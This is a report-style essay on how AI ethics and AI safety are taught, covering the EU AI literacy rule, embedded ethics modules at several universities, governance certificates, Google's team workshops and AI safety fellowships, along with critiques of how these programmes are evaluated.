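The European Union's *Article 4 AI literacy* (2024) originally required these organisations to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy". *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, weakened this requirement. Organisations must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but they need not guarantee any particular level in any individual. They must still consider what their staff already know, where they will use the system and whom it will affect. The change took effect on 27 July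 2026, according to the Slovenian regulator's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

EU legislators explained that a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation and especially burdened smaller firms. The old wording was already soft, but it specified a result, so a regulator could ask whether staff knew enough. Under the new wording, a regulator would more naturally ask what the employer did to help staff learn.

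Employers have a lot of freedom in how they comply with Article 4. According to *AI literacy*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the article does not require a standard course, a certificate or an AI officer. The regulator recommends that employers keep training records and combine technical, legal and ethical content in stages, ending with role-specific training. This is quite close to an integrated curriculum, but it isn't binding.

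Even the old version did not require ethics education. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding needed to make informed use of AI and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. Someone who uses AI to defraud pensioners could meet that definition. Literacy training might help the engineer with the triage software notice the problem by explaining that error rates can differ between groups of patients. But Article 4 does not require her employer to teach her how to weigh those patients' interests against a release date, or what to do if her manager overrules her. It also places no duty on universities as teachers of future engineers, so it does not directly change divided degrees.

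### Full degrees and too few teachers

Universities' reasons for the division tend to reinforce one another. *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education* (Kopec, Magnani and colleagues, 2022) collects several from earlier literature. Computing degrees have little room for an ethics course. Most departments don't require one, so they don't hire specialists to teach it. Existing staff often lack the training, and many who could teach the subject would rather not. Students, perhaps sensing this, tend to find required ethics courses annoying or irrelevant.

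Kopec and colleagues' account is plausible, but they summarise other people's work, some of it from 1994 and 2006, and did not measure how common each obstacle is. There is also some reason to doubt that degrees are full. At 45 hours per course, the entire CS2023 core, including mathematics, would fill six courses. Departments chose much of the rest of the degree, so the lack of room partly reflects their priorities.

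Still, every topic has defenders, and technical topics are growing too. ACM has agreed to consider a suggestion to increase the core hours for AI in the next edition.

The shortage of qualified teachers is harder to dismiss, because most computing teachers, as the CS2023 task force observes, are not moral philosophers. The task force notes that nobody expects students to prove something by induction before they have taken discrete mathematics, often in a mathematics department, yet computing departments often expect them to analyse an ethical problem with no preparation in philosophy. Methods of ethical analysis are the part of ethics that computing teachers are least prepared to teach, and the task force admits that they are also the one part of its ethics area that does not fit easily into technical courses. The policy of spreading ethics through the degree therefore works least well for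 these methods.

*Fostering Ethics in AI* (Raina, Mundra and colleagues, 2023) reports 60 live-poll responses from teachers in India at three workshops on AI education. Fifty-four of the teachers had already taught a course in AI. When asked about ethical challenges, they named privacy more often than any other concern. They then designed a system to recommend school lunches, using a grid to consider what pupils, parents, doctors and school managers would each want. Afterwards, their answers were spread more evenly across privacy, fairness, reliability and explainability.

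In group discussions, the teachers repeatedly said they needed a framework for preparing ethics lessons. Ethical issues came up in their classes now and then, but they had no session set aside for them. They had chosen to attend a workshop, and the organisers had just shown them a framework, so the request may be less spontaneous than it sounds. Still, it suggests that some teachers are willing to cover ethics but don't know how.

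Materials exist for teachers who have never studied ethics. *Multiple Approaches for Teaching Responsible Computing* (2025), for example, shows how to cover and assess CS2023's ethics topics across undergraduate courses. But these teachers also need time to learn the subject, which materials alone don't provide.

Lack of time and training is a more basic problem in Bangladesh. *Bangladesh's AI Readiness* (Sultana, Samad and colleagues, 2026) draws on documents from 35 computing and related programmes and interviews with 25 students, nine teachers and 25 people working in industry. The students and teachers came from five programmes, none of which had a dedicated course on AI ethics. Teachers had no regular training even in AI itself and kept up through self-study, occasional workshops and free online courses. Many students learned the mathematics of neural networks without training one, because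 their universities lacked the hardware. Ethics teaching therefore has to compete with basic technical training, which students also lack.

Sultana and colleagues argue that once a curriculum leaves ethics out, there is little pressure to add it, since teachers are untrained, syllabuses are full and employers don't ask for it. But one senior manager they interviewed has a good reason to ask universities for it. The manager described a recent graduate who used real students' data without consent to build an essay-scoring model for a government project. The model put rural students at a disadvantage and leaked personal information, and the company lost a major contract.

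The interviews help describe the problems but can't show how common they are, because nine teachers are too few to represent a country's universities. The reported interview times are also inconsistent. Sultana and colleagues state that each interview lasted 45 to 60 minutes, which makes at least 44 hours for 59 people, but they report only about six hours of recordings.

### Who pays for joint teaching

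Someone has to pay the philosophers who teach in computing courses. Kopec and colleagues describe how Northeastern University in Boston staffed the ethics modules that philosophers have run in its computing courses since 2019. The Mozilla Foundation, a non-profit that promotes an open internet, provided the initial money. Over time the core team included three postdoctoral researchers, a research administrator, a computer scientist and four philosophers. Northeastern then created permanent teaching posts held jointly in philosophy and computer science.

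In autumn 2021, two philosophers in these joint posts ran modules in seven sections of five courses, with 462 students enrolled at the start. By our count, this took 12 class sessions, or 20 hours. Developing and running the modules counted as one course in the philosophers' teaching loads. That's a small teaching load for so many students, although a few may have been counted twice because they were enrolled in two of the courses.

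Northeastern did this without a doctoral programme in philosophy, so Kopec and colleagues think many other universities could do the same. But they would have to decide how the work counts. A philosophy department that lends a teacher to computing can offer its own students one course fewer, and may reasonably ask for something in return. If the module doesn't count towards anyone's teaching load, someone is teaching it as a favour, and it will probably end when that person gets busy or leaves. A grant postpones this problem for a few years.

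Money can also divide departments when computing is the poorer one, the reverse of the usual picture in which a rich computing department neglects the humanities. One teacher in Bangladesh told Sultana and colleagues that older, more influential departments, such as physics and social science, get priority for funds and space. In a university like that, a computing department short of working computers might see a joint course with social scientists as one more claim on its budget.

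Promotion criteria may also keep the teaching divided, though the case for this rests more on how academic careers generally work than on evidence about AI ethics teaching. A young philosopher who spends a term learning enough about databases to teach a good ethics session has less time to write philosophy papers for a promotion committee to read. A computer scientist who writes about teaching may face the same problem. But Kopec and colleagues do not list promotion among the obstacles, and the Bangladeshi teachers complained mainly about training, equipment and approval.

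### Slow course approval

Another teacher in Bangladesh complained that curriculum changes need several approvals, from the university's academic board and the national University Grants Commission. These can take months or years, by which time the new content is often out of date. But a third teacher said his department had revised its AI syllabus within the previous two years, with advice from industry. Slow approval may therefore stop mainly the changes that nobody is pushing hard for.

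In India, too, freedom to change a course seems to help little if the teacher lacks the time, knowledge or wish to do so. Most of the teachers at the workshops worked at institutions where the university sets the curriculum, so they could not simply add a topic. But even in a sample of institutions where teachers could shape their own courses, Raina and colleagues found that 44% of those offering AI courses did not mention AI ethics in their course descriptions. Mittal, Parthasarathy and Joshi (2025), in *AI Ethics Education in India*, later found AI ethics in only 75 of 3,395 computing syllabuses from leading engineering institutions.

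Accreditors are slow too. In July 2026, ABET's computing commission approved a draft requirement to teach the responsible use of AI, but only for a year of comment. CSAB, which helps ABET develop its computing criteria, expects a final decision in autumn 2027, about five years after the release of ChatGPT. The law can also change faster than a university can respond. A class on Article 4 approved in spring 2026 would have covered outdated wording by August.

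However, this excuses some omissions better than others. Methods for working out who is harmed by an error stay useful longer than details of the law and of current models, which go out of date quickly. A department could get approval once for a course on such methods and let the teacher choose new cases each year.

Sultana and colleagues suggest that teachers could add short units on fairness, privacy and accountability to existing courses without waiting for a full reform. This may be part of the appeal of embedded modules, which need neither a new course nor much space. But a module can also be dropped easily, because no rule obliges the next teacher to keep it.

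### One university's ethics courses

The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign is an example of what can happen when departments add ethics courses independently. Wiley, a librarian there, searched the 2019 to 2022 course catalogue for titles and descriptions that mentioned ethics, professional conduct, research integrity or similar terms. The search found 41 courses in more than 20 departments. Philosophy had eight, computer science three and information science two, while most other departments had one each. Only one of the 41 was explicitly an engineering course.

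Wiley concludes that the university has no coordinated strategy and that ethics teaching often depends on individual teachers' initiative. The catalogue shows that the courses are scattered but not why, and Wiley did not interview the people who teach them. The search would miss an ethics module inside a machine learning course unless the catalogue mentioned it, so engineering students may get more ethics teaching than the single course suggests.

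Not all of this scatter is a problem. Some of the 41 courses are in nutrition, special education and military science, and there is no obvious reason for a dietitian and an army officer to study ethics together. The case for joint teaching is stronger for a future engineer and lawyer who may work on the same hiring system. At Illinois, each could find a relevant course, but nothing in the pattern Wiley describes would bring them into the same one.

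### Exclusion or a division of labour

Money and timetables may not fully explain the division. *You Can't Sit With Us* (Raji, Scheuerman and Amironesei, 2021) argues that computing shuts out other disciplines' knowledge even when it teaches ethics, a practice it calls "exclusionary pedagogy". In its view, computing departments reduce ethics to the parts that suit computational methods and don't engage with how the humanities and social sciences produce knowledge. Students then, it says, come to believe that a good engineer can be an "ethical unicorn" who handles the ethics alone. The paper draws on computing education literature and a review of AI ethics syllabuses, and calls for the disciplines to collaborate properly in teaching.

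Garrett and colleagues thought technical courses often treated fairness and privacy as mathematical problems. Kopec and colleagues report from their own teaching that many students expect any moral problem with a technology to have a technical solution, or think a formula can settle the trade-offs. CS2023 gives 55 core hours to mathematics and two to methods of ethical analysis.

CS2023, however, seems to agree with much of the criticism. It calls ignoring the lessons of moral philosophy "hubris" and encourages departments to use courses from the humanities and social sciences. Javed and colleagues also found that computing departments' ethics courses gave a fair share of their content to law, society and philosophy. But that finding rests on word counts, which do not show whether students read a sociologist's work or a computing lecturer's summary of it, and Raji and colleagues would object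 to the summary.

It is also hard to tell from syllabuses whether a department excludes other disciplines by choice or lacks the money to include them. A department that looks down on sociology may publish the same course description as one that cannot afford a sociologist. A better test is what departments do when someone offers to pay. At Northeastern, computing teachers let philosophers into their classes, and some helped plan and run the sessions. This suggests that funding is a real constraint and not only a pretext, though one university's example doesn't show that others would do the same.

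Separate teaching also has a good defence. Specialists need depth, and studying other subjects leaves less time for it. A lawyer who advises on discrimination claims needs years of law, and a term on neural networks would replace something she will use more often. An engineer who has read a little moral philosophy may be overconfident about it. On this view, universities should train people well in their own subjects and leave employers to combine them in teams. The objection to ethical unicorns supports this view, because if engineers cannot do everything, other people must do part of the work. Northeastern's programme deliberately divides the teaching, with trained ethicists leading the parts they know best.

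This defence is weakest where one specialist has to hand a problem to another. Kopec and colleagues found that many of their students already thought designers could leave moral problems to a compliance board, or that the law would settle what to do. These students took the existence of other specialists as a reason not to look for problems themselves.

In the triage case, this would be enough to cause harm. The engineer is the person most likely to notice that error rates differ between groups of patients. A lawyer could advise whether the difference is unlawful, and a senior nurse could judge how much it matters on the ward, but neither can help if the engineer says nothing. The lawyer could also miss the problem by asking only for the overall error rate.

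A division of labour can be reasonable, but only if each specialist knows enough about the others' work to recognise when to call on them. This requires much less training than a second degree. An engineer might need to check results by group and know which differences to show a lawyer, while a lawyer might need to know that an acceptable average can hide a serious error. They could learn these things in separate courses. It is harder to see how separate courses would teach them to explain a problem to someone from another field, or to keep asking questions when the first answer makes no sense to them.

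## Training by employers, certificates and AI safety programmes

After university, AI professionals get most of their ethics teaching from short courses and workshops. A certificate in AI governance takes about 30 hours of study, an employer's workshop one or two days, and an introductory AI safety course about 25 hours. Only the research fellowships last for months. Each provider teaches its own part of the subject, so the training mostly remains divided as it is in universities. Providers publish plenty of participant numbers but very little data that could show whether the training changes decisions.

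### A certificate in AI governance

The IAPP, an association that began with privacy professionals, offers the Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional (AIGP) credential. Its *AIGP Candidate Handbook* (2024) lists the intended candidates, including compliance officers, risk managers, lawyers, data scientists, AI project managers and social scientists. That is an unusually wide audience, although the list doesn't show who takes the exam.

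An outline called the body of knowledge sets out what candidates must learn. IAPP published the first version in six parts and expected to review it every six months, much more often than most universities revise a course. The current version, in IAPP's *AIGP Study Guide* (2026), took effect in February 2026 and has four parts. The first covers what AI is, why it needs governance and which policies an organisation should set. The second covers privacy law, other existing laws, laws written specifically for AI, and industry standards. The third covers a system's design, training data, testing, release and monitoring. The fourth covers deployment, including how to decide whether to use a system and how to assess it. A hospital manager choosing between two diagnostic products would probably learn more from the fourth part than from most university courses on AI ethics.

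The exam has 100 multiple-choice questions and lasts three hours, which allows 1.8 minutes per question. Some questions use case studies, but there are no essays. In one sample question, candidates choose the primary purpose of an AI impact assessment from four options, such as understanding a system's benefits and harms or its return on investment. In another, they pick three things to monitor once a model is in use.

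Questions like these test whether someone knows what a procedure is for. Suppose the company selling the triage software employs a compliance officer with an AIGP. He would know that somebody should assess possible harms before release, and that might lead someone to open the table of error rates by patient group. But his certificate is no evidence that he could tell a serious disparity in that table from a trivial one, or that he would resist a manager who wanted to release the software anyway.

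None of the outline's 13 headings mentions moral reasoning, reporting a problem or losing control of an advanced system. Candidates may cover some of these topics under broader headings, but 30 hours of study allows only a little over two hours per heading. IAPP's *Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional*, the web page for the credential, says a holder "can ensure safety and trust" in AI development and deployment. The study guide says the certificate shows "a fundamental understanding of AI governance", which is closer to what a multiple-choice exam can establish.

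### Google's workshops for engineering teams

Companies usually train employees individually, on subjects such as the code of conduct, data security and how to report misconduct. Lange, Keeling and colleagues (2023), in *Engaging Engineering Teams Through Moral Imagination*, argue that this neglects teams, which make many of the design decisions. They point out that teams at Google have a lot of autonomy, and that an engineer who comes back from a course with new concerns still has to persuade the rest of the team. Their workshops therefore bring a whole team together to work on its current project. They define moral imagination as the ability to notice that one's view of a decision is limited, and to imagine other perspectives that reveal new options.

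*Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration* (Lange, Keeling and colleagues, 2026) describes how a workshop runs. A team volunteers, usually through its lead or product manager. The facilitators first meet whoever made the request to learn about the project and any tensions in the team. They then write a story that sets the team's technology in the future, typically five or ten years ahead. For the triage software, the story might take place in a city where hospitals have stopped training nurses to rank patients.

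At the workshop, team members first discuss the values behind their work. They then take assigned roles in the story, such as user, regulator or someone trying to abuse the system, and argue against each other. Next they discuss what is at stake, who is affected and what they don't know. Facilitators briefly introduce moral theories as different ways of looking at a problem. Finally, the team writes "responsibility objectives", specific commitments that go into its ordinary planning documents. The triage team might commit to checking error rates for patients with interpreters before every release.

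Google ran more than 70 of these workshops between 2019 and 2025, for about 1,000 people. It had run more than 50 by mid-2023, so the programme seems to have grown slowly since then.

Lange and colleagues identified 23 ways workshops can fail, using facilitators' notes, interviews and observation of ten workshops. In one session, a facilitator made a mistake about the team's system and several engineers withdrew, until a colleague with more technical knowledge admitted the error and explained why the ethical point still held. In another, a senior manager spoke first and the junior staff went quiet. The facilitators began collecting written answers before discussion, and by the afternoon junior engineers were challenging the manager's account. Some participants arrived hostile because earlier corporate ethics training had seemed abstract and useless, so bad training may make later training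 harder.

None of this measures whether the workshops improve decisions. Lange and colleagues reported in 2023 that they were studying effectiveness separately, but their 2026 paper still has no formal outcome measures. Its best evidence is that teams who wrote their objectives into planning documents kept discussing them, while workshops that ended in general discussion usually had little visible effect afterwards. This is plausible, but the follow-up was not systematic, and the most committed teams may have been more likely both to write objectives and to keep to them. The facilitators also acknowledge that they worked for Google and had an interest in the programme's success.

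The workshop was also voluntary, and teams near a launch sometimes postponed it, so the engineer with nine days left before release might never have attended one. A compulsory workshop would reach her team, but Lange and colleagues have no data on compulsory workshops and suspect people would resent them.

### What AI safety courses teach

BlueDot Impact, a non-profit, runs free online courses on AI safety, AI governance and biosecurity. Participants read for two or three hours, then discuss the material for two hours in a facilitated group of about eight. Most courses have let participants choose between a five-day and a five-week schedule.

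BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy*, the course it has recommended as a starting point, takes 25 hours and is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Its outline starts with competition between developers and the causes of AI progress, then covers three "pathways to harm": loss of control, authoritarianism and biological misuse. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop a system whose aims they did not intend. Biological misuse includes using AI to help create a dangerous pathogen. After a unit on possible responses, participants choose a problem to work on and make a plan. In Rest's terms, this last unit addresses motivation, though more for pursuing a career than for making any particular decision.

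A separate technical course covers current safety methods and their gaps. BlueDot Impact's *Frontier AI Governance* takes about 40 hours and is open to people from policy, law, journalism and similar fields. An earlier 2026 outline from BlueDot covered how outside organisations test models, how to read a system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks), and how races between developers affect governance. The exercises included preparing briefings and arguing against one's own position.

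The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in San Francisco, covers a wider range of topics in its textbook and the online course based on it. The book begins with four sources of catastrophic risk: malicious use, an AI race, careless organisations and rogue AI. Later chapters cover safety engineering, machine ethics (including fairness) and governance.

University AI ethics courses emphasise bias, and some also cover privacy, but the outline of *AGI Strategy* lists neither topic. Trust and human oversight, the topic closest to loss of control, hardly appeared in the university papers that Hillis and colleagues reviewed. The university evidence is older, and courses have probably changed since, but a professional could easily complete one kind of training without hearing much about the topics covered in the other.

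Both groups would benefit from the habit of asking what a test failed to cover. An engineer trained on fairness might think to check the triage software's errors by patient group but not to ask whether a safety test missed dangerous behaviour that appears only in real use, while a BlueDot graduate might do the reverse.

Some programmes combine the topics. Harvard Kennedy School's *Foundations of AI Governance* covers privacy, fairness and existential risk, and is designed for students from law, computer science, social science and policy. OpenAI's *Safety Fellowship*, which runs from September 2026 to February 2027, supports research on ethics and privacy as well as misuse and the oversight of AI agents. The division is therefore a choice of emphasis that course designers can change.

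### Participants and alumni

BlueDot Impact's first AI safety course had 400 participants in 2022, and by November 2026 the organisation had trained more than 10,000 people, according to its *About us* page. That total includes people who studied biosecurity and may include people who did not finish a course.

Research fellowships are much smaller and more intensive. MATS, one of the largest, pairs fellows with mentors from organisations such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute. Fellows learn mainly by doing research with their mentors, on subjects that include policy and technical governance. The summer 2026 programme lasted 12 weeks and provided a $15,000 stipend, housing and a $12,000 computing budget. MATS moved to three cohorts a year in 2026.

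When recruiting for summer 2026, MATS counted 446 fellows over four years and reported that about 80% of its alumni worked directly in AI safety or security. An earlier MATS recruitment post gave the same percentage, but only for people who had graduated before 2025. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) covers the first four cohorts. Of the 72 alumni who answered a survey in early to mid-2024, 78% were working on AI alignment or control, which is research on making AI systems do what people intend and limiting the damage if they don't.

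Only 46% of alumni answered that survey, which implies there were about 157 alumni, of whom about 56 reported such work. The true share could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the others were doing it, to 90%, if all of them were. Neither extreme is likely, but the survey alone can't narrow the range. People with good news are probably more willing to reply.

A later MATS survey, from the third quarter of 2025, has similar problems. It received 123 responses, which MATS warns came disproportionately from engaged and successful alumni. In the results table, between 83% and 100% of each cohort worked at an AI safety organisation, but the accompanying text gives "50–80%+". When respondents named what had helped them, 32 chose better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. A stronger CV or a reference can help someone get a job without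 making them better at judging whether a model is safe.

Results from other fellowships are comparable. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Chris Clay examined more than 600 profiles from nine fellowships. Preliminary results showed that around 80% of alumni were still in AI safety. More than 10% had gone on to another fellowship.

Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist, audited 17 AI safety programmes in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026). Only two published a response rate for the survey behind their claims, and none published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other group. BlueDot, for example, advertised that 25% of its graduates land "impactful roles" within six months, without defining the term or giving the number of graduates.

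### Why a high job rate can mislead

Even a complete and accurate job rate would not show a fellowship's effect, because fellowships choose people who were already likely to enter the field. MATS had about 2,200 applicants for its summer 2026 cohort and made about 120 offers (MATS, 2026). MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* lists "AI safety motivation" among the review scores for an earlier cohort. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* found that a reference from an AI safety organisation also counts in an applicant's favour.

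Suppose a fellowship has 1,000 applicants, of whom 200 are highly motivated and 800 less so. Without training, 70% of the highly motivated applicants and 10% of the others would find AI safety jobs within two years. The fellowship admits 100 people, 90 of them highly motivated, and teaches them nothing useful.

| Applicants | Highly motivated | Less motivated | In AI safety jobs after two years | Job rate |
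|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted | 90 | 10 | 63 + 1 = 64 | 64% |
| Rejected | 110 | 790 | 77 + 79 = 156 | 17% |

The fellowship could truthfully advertise that 64% of its alumni work in AI safety, nearly four times the rate among rejected applicants, even though all of that difference comes from selection. If the real rate were 80%, the training might have added 16 percentage points, or the fellows might have been more motivated than the organisers thought, and the job rate alone isn't enough to tell which.

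A fairer comparison would use the applicants who only just missed a place. If 85 of the next 100 on the list were highly motivated, 61 of the 100 would find jobs without the fellowship. The gap would shrink from 47 points to three, much closer to the true effect of zero. Thomas-Walters proposes a version of this called regression discontinuity, which tests for a jump in outcomes at the admission cutoff. Programmes already hold application scores, and many outcomes are public on LinkedIn, so they could do this for past cohorts without changing how they admit people. Most cohorts are too small to give a clear answer on their own, so programmes would need to pool their data.

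MATS's records offer some support for this approach. In three cohorts, information from applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows. If scores predict performance this weakly, people just above and just below the cutoff are probably similar. However, rejected applicants often try again. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 569 of roughly 2,200 applicants had applied before. Some who narrowly miss the cutoff will eventually get the same training, or a place on another fellowship, which would make the first programme's effect look smaller than it was.

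In the discussion of the audit, Ryan Kidd of MATS objected that the programme mainly tries to get talented people into AI safety faster, whether or not they would have got there anyway. That is a reasonable aim, and checking who has a job at a single point in time could miss it entirely. Researchers could test whether MATS achieves it by comparing how long fellows and narrowly rejected applicants take to find their first job. Kidd instead cited a survey in which 78% of those who replied thought that, without MATS, their publication would "possibly" or "probably" not exist. An answer of "possibly" is weak evidence, and people may not know what they would have done otherwise.

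He also argued against choosing fellows by lottery, because it could select weaker fellows and waste scarce mentors' time when advanced AI may be only a few years away. This is a serious objection to a randomised trial, but it does not apply to studying people MATS has already accepted or rejected.

Even a good comparison of jobs would not show whether someone equally capable would otherwise have filled the post. It would also measure careers rather than the decisions people make in those jobs. An alumnus at an AI company who argues for delaying an unsafe release and one who helps to ship it count equally towards the 80%.

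## What classroom evaluations found

Students generally like ethics sessions in their technical courses, and report more interest in ethics and more confidence about handling it afterwards. At the University of Toronto, these gains were clearly larger than in a course without such sessions. There is much less evidence that the sessions make students better at noticing ethical problems or reasoning about them, because most evaluators asked students to rate themselves and few gave them a problem to work on.

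### How a module is made

Harvard piloted embedded modules in 14 courses from spring 2017 to spring 2018. *Embedded EthiCS* explains that for each module, a computer science teacher and a philosopher looked for a topic already in the course that raised an ethical question. They developed case studies for one or two class sessions and a related assignment. The philosopher, usually a doctoral student, then taught the sessions.

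Grosz and colleagues found it important for the computer scientist teaching the course to attend the sessions, join in, and bring up ethics at other times in the course. They also wanted the assignment to count towards the grade, however little, so that students would see the module as part of the course.

The module for the introductory machine learning course was about discrimination. The philosopher began with theories of what makes discrimination wrong, then described an employer whose hiring practice had a sound business reason but whose results correlated with applicants' race. On one type of theory, discrimination means treating people differently because of their group, so this employer may have done nothing wrong. On another, it means keeping a disadvantaged group disadvantaged, which an employer can do without considering race. Students discussed whether the case was discrimination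 on each view.

They then studied mathematical definitions of fairness and a proof that some of these definitions conflict. In a simplified example, a program labels some defendants high-risk. In group A, 50 of 100 people will reoffend, and in group B, 20 of 100 will. The program labels 80% of the reoffenders in each group, and 80% of the people it labels in each group do reoffend. It therefore labels 50 people in group A, ten of them wrongly, and 20 in group B, four of them wrongly. So 20% of the people in group A who would not have reoffended get the label (10 of 50), but only 5% of those in group B (4 of 80). When groups reoffend at different rates, a program that identifies any reoffenders can make all three percentages equal across groups only if it never labels anyone wrongly.

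Better programming won't remove this conflict, so someone has to decide which kind of equality matters most. The Harvard students applied the ideas to COMPAS, software that predicts whether offenders will commit another crime. For the assignment, they designed a hiring algorithm and defended their choices.

In another module, part of a course on designing interactive systems, students imagined they were developers deciding whether to make their company's website usable by disabled people, even if they had to do the work in their own time. Later, in their final design project, they had to say whether they would be obliged to make their own product inclusive if they sold it. In this exercise, students have to consider what they might give up to act well, which they don't have to do when they discuss other people's scandals.

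Toronto's modules are similar. A typical one has two hours of class time, some preparation beforehand, and graded work, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Embedded Ethics Education Initiative*. Machine learning students, for example, learn how recommender systems work and then discuss whether these systems should give people what they prefer or promote something else, such as well-being.

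At Northeastern, sessions averaged 100 minutes. Kopec and colleagues built them around a case, a group task and an analysis of the stakeholders, meaning everyone the technology might affect, and followed them with a graded assignment. In a good stakeholder analysis of the triage software, an engineer would ask which patients it might affect instead of listing only "patients", and might then look for those who came with an interpreter.

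### What Harvard's students thought

Harvard asked students to complete a short survey after each session. In every course, at least 80% of respondents agreed that the session was interesting. More than 80% in most courses wanted to learn more about ethics in later computer science courses.

Fewer students thought the session had helped them think more clearly about the issues. The lowest figure, 60%, came from the introductory AI course, although 100% of respondents there wanted more ethics. All five percentages for that course are multiples of 20, as they would be if only five students had replied. The published results don't include the number of replies, so one student's answer could account for a 20-point difference between two courses.

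Harvard's evaluation of the pilot relied on student surveys and informal comments from faculty. The surveys were a reasonable way to find out whether the pilot was worth continuing, but they can't show whether students changed, because Harvard did not ask the same questions before the sessions. The assignments could have provided better evidence. For example, a teacher could have scored each student's defence of a hiring algorithm for whether the student noticed the conflict between fairness measures and gave a good reason for choosing one.

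Grosz and colleagues hypothesised that repeated practice throughout a degree would make ethical thinking a habit, even during technical work. They did not expect any single module to produce ethically minded designers. They acknowledged that testing the hypothesis would mean following students for years, perhaps into their careers, and comparing the programme with other approaches.

### Northeastern's before-and-after survey

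Northeastern surveyed students before and after its modules. The researchers preregistered the study, meaning they recorded their plans before collecting the data, which makes it harder to try many analyses and publish only the flattering ones. They could match answers from both surveys for 189 of the 431 students (44%).

Students rated their agreement with statements on a five-point scale. The table shows three of the average ratings.

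| Question | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology design is value-laden | 3.87 | 4.21 | +0.34 |
| Moral implications matter | 4.57 | 4.65 | +0.08 |
| Check question | 3.63 | 3.71 | +0.08 |

The modules should not have changed answers to the check question, but scores on it rose anyway, perhaps because students were slightly more inclined to agree the second time, or by chance. If the same drift affected every question, subtracting it leaves about 0.26 of the 0.34-point rise on value-laden design and none of the rise on moral implications.

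That may underrate the modules, because most students already agreed strongly that moral implications matter. The average started at 4.57, only 0.43 points below the maximum of 5. The rise of 0.08 was about 19% of the largest possible rise, compared with 6% for the check question and 30% for value-laden design. So the modules may have had a small effect on this question that the scale could not show clearly. A better scale would have included statements that fewer students agreed with at the start, such as that a team should delay a profitable release to investigate harm to a small group.

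The clearest result is therefore that more students came to accept that technology design involves values. This belief is useful because an engineer who thinks design is neutral has little reason to look for ethical problems in it. But it is also the main message of a module on values, and students can agree with it without being able to apply it.

Kopec and colleagues had no control group, so they could not separate the effect of the modules from that of other classes or news events during the term. The lack of matched answers for 56% of students could also have skewed the results if those who disliked the modules were less likely to complete the second survey.

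### Toronto's comparison group

*Embedding Ethics in Computer Science Courses* (2022), the Toronto team's first evaluation, had a control group. In winter 2021, the team added two modules, in weeks 8 and 12, to a second programming course for computer science majors. Both were about COVID-19 contact tracing, which can protect public health but reduce privacy. Students argued for the interests of an assigned stakeholder group, such as health professionals or people who cared most about privacy, so they could speak without revealing their own opinions. They also did a short writing exercise worth 1% of the course grade. The control group was students in a different second programming course, which had no modules.

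Both groups answered six questions about their interest in ethical issues in technology and their confidence in dealing with them. Their answers were added up to give a score out of 42. The team later called this scale Ethics Attitudes and Self-Efficacy, or EASE. The averages below are from *Notes on : ‘Embedding Ethics in Computer Science Courses’*, a reader's summary of the paper.

| Group | Students | Before | After | Change |
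|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two modules | 217 | 28.14 | 32.39 | +4.25 |
| No modules | 624 | 27.87 | 28.21 | +0.34 |

Students who took the modules gained 3.91 points more than the others, or about two-thirds of a point per question. To compare this with other studies, we divided it by the standard deviation of the starting scores (about 6.7), which measures how widely students differed, and got an effect size of 0.58. If the scores follow a bell curve, an average student who took the modules ended up above roughly 70% of the comparison group. That is a substantial change in attitude for about four hours of class time.

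The main weakness is that the course students took determined their group, so assignment wasn't random. In the module group, 24% of students were women and 6% were the first in their family to attend college or university, compared with 38% and 15% in the comparison group. The groups' almost identical starting scores are reassuring, but they don't rule out other differences between the courses. A more enthusiastic teacher, for instance, could have raised scores even without a philosopher.

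Toronto could quite easily run a stronger study. The Schwartz Reisman Institute counts over 10,000 enrolments a year in courses with these modules. If several sections of a course are due to get a new module, the university could choose by lottery which sections get it first and compare them with the rest. Every student could still take the module before graduating.

### Whether more modules help more

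The same team's 2023 paper, *Is More Better When Embedding Ethics in CS Courses?*, examined the effect of having modules in several courses. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) summarises its main results. The gain from a student's first module appeared again, so the 2022 result was probably not a fluke. Students who had modules in several courses in one semester reported no more confidence than students who had one module. Scores fell between semesters, but another module restored them to the earlier level.

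The Toronto team concluded that a modest number of modules, spread over a degree, may be enough to maintain positive attitudes and confidence. That would help universities with few philosophers. It also suggests that a university should spread its modules over several years rather than put three into one term.

But the scale can't show whether additional modules teach additional skills. Suppose a student's first module, on privacy, convinces her that ethics is interesting and that she can discuss it. A second, on unequal error rates, might teach her to break results down by group without making her more confident in general. Her score would stay the same, so a programme that relied on it might drop the second module, even though that may be the one that would help her with the triage software.

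The fall between semesters is also hard to interpret. Students may have lost interest, or they may have discovered that ethical problems are harder than they seemed in class, in which case their lower confidence would be more accurate. Either way, a survey taken right after a module poorly predicts how students will feel a few months later.

### Toronto students on work placements

Most classroom studies end with the course, but the Toronto team also followed students into industrial and research placements. *Do Embedded Ethics Modules Have Impact Beyond the Classroom?* (Horton, Liu and colleagues, 2024) examined whether students who had taken the modules were better at recognising ethical issues at work, whether they thought the modules had helped them deal with those issues, and whether the modules led them to learn more about ethics on their own. The results suggested that the modules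 can have these effects, though the team cautioned that the questions need more research.

Some students' comments describe actual decisions. One who worked as a data engineer came across what looked like personal data, wondered whether the company had collected it ethically, and handled it more carefully. Another added accessibility features nobody had asked for. Others said they had found the right words for their concerns. Having those words might have helped the triage engineer write up her finding.

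These comments show that students sometimes use what they learned, but not how often, because the university selected the comments for a page promoting the programme. They also don't show that the modules changed what students did. A student who cares about accessibility might have added the features anyway and credited the module afterwards.

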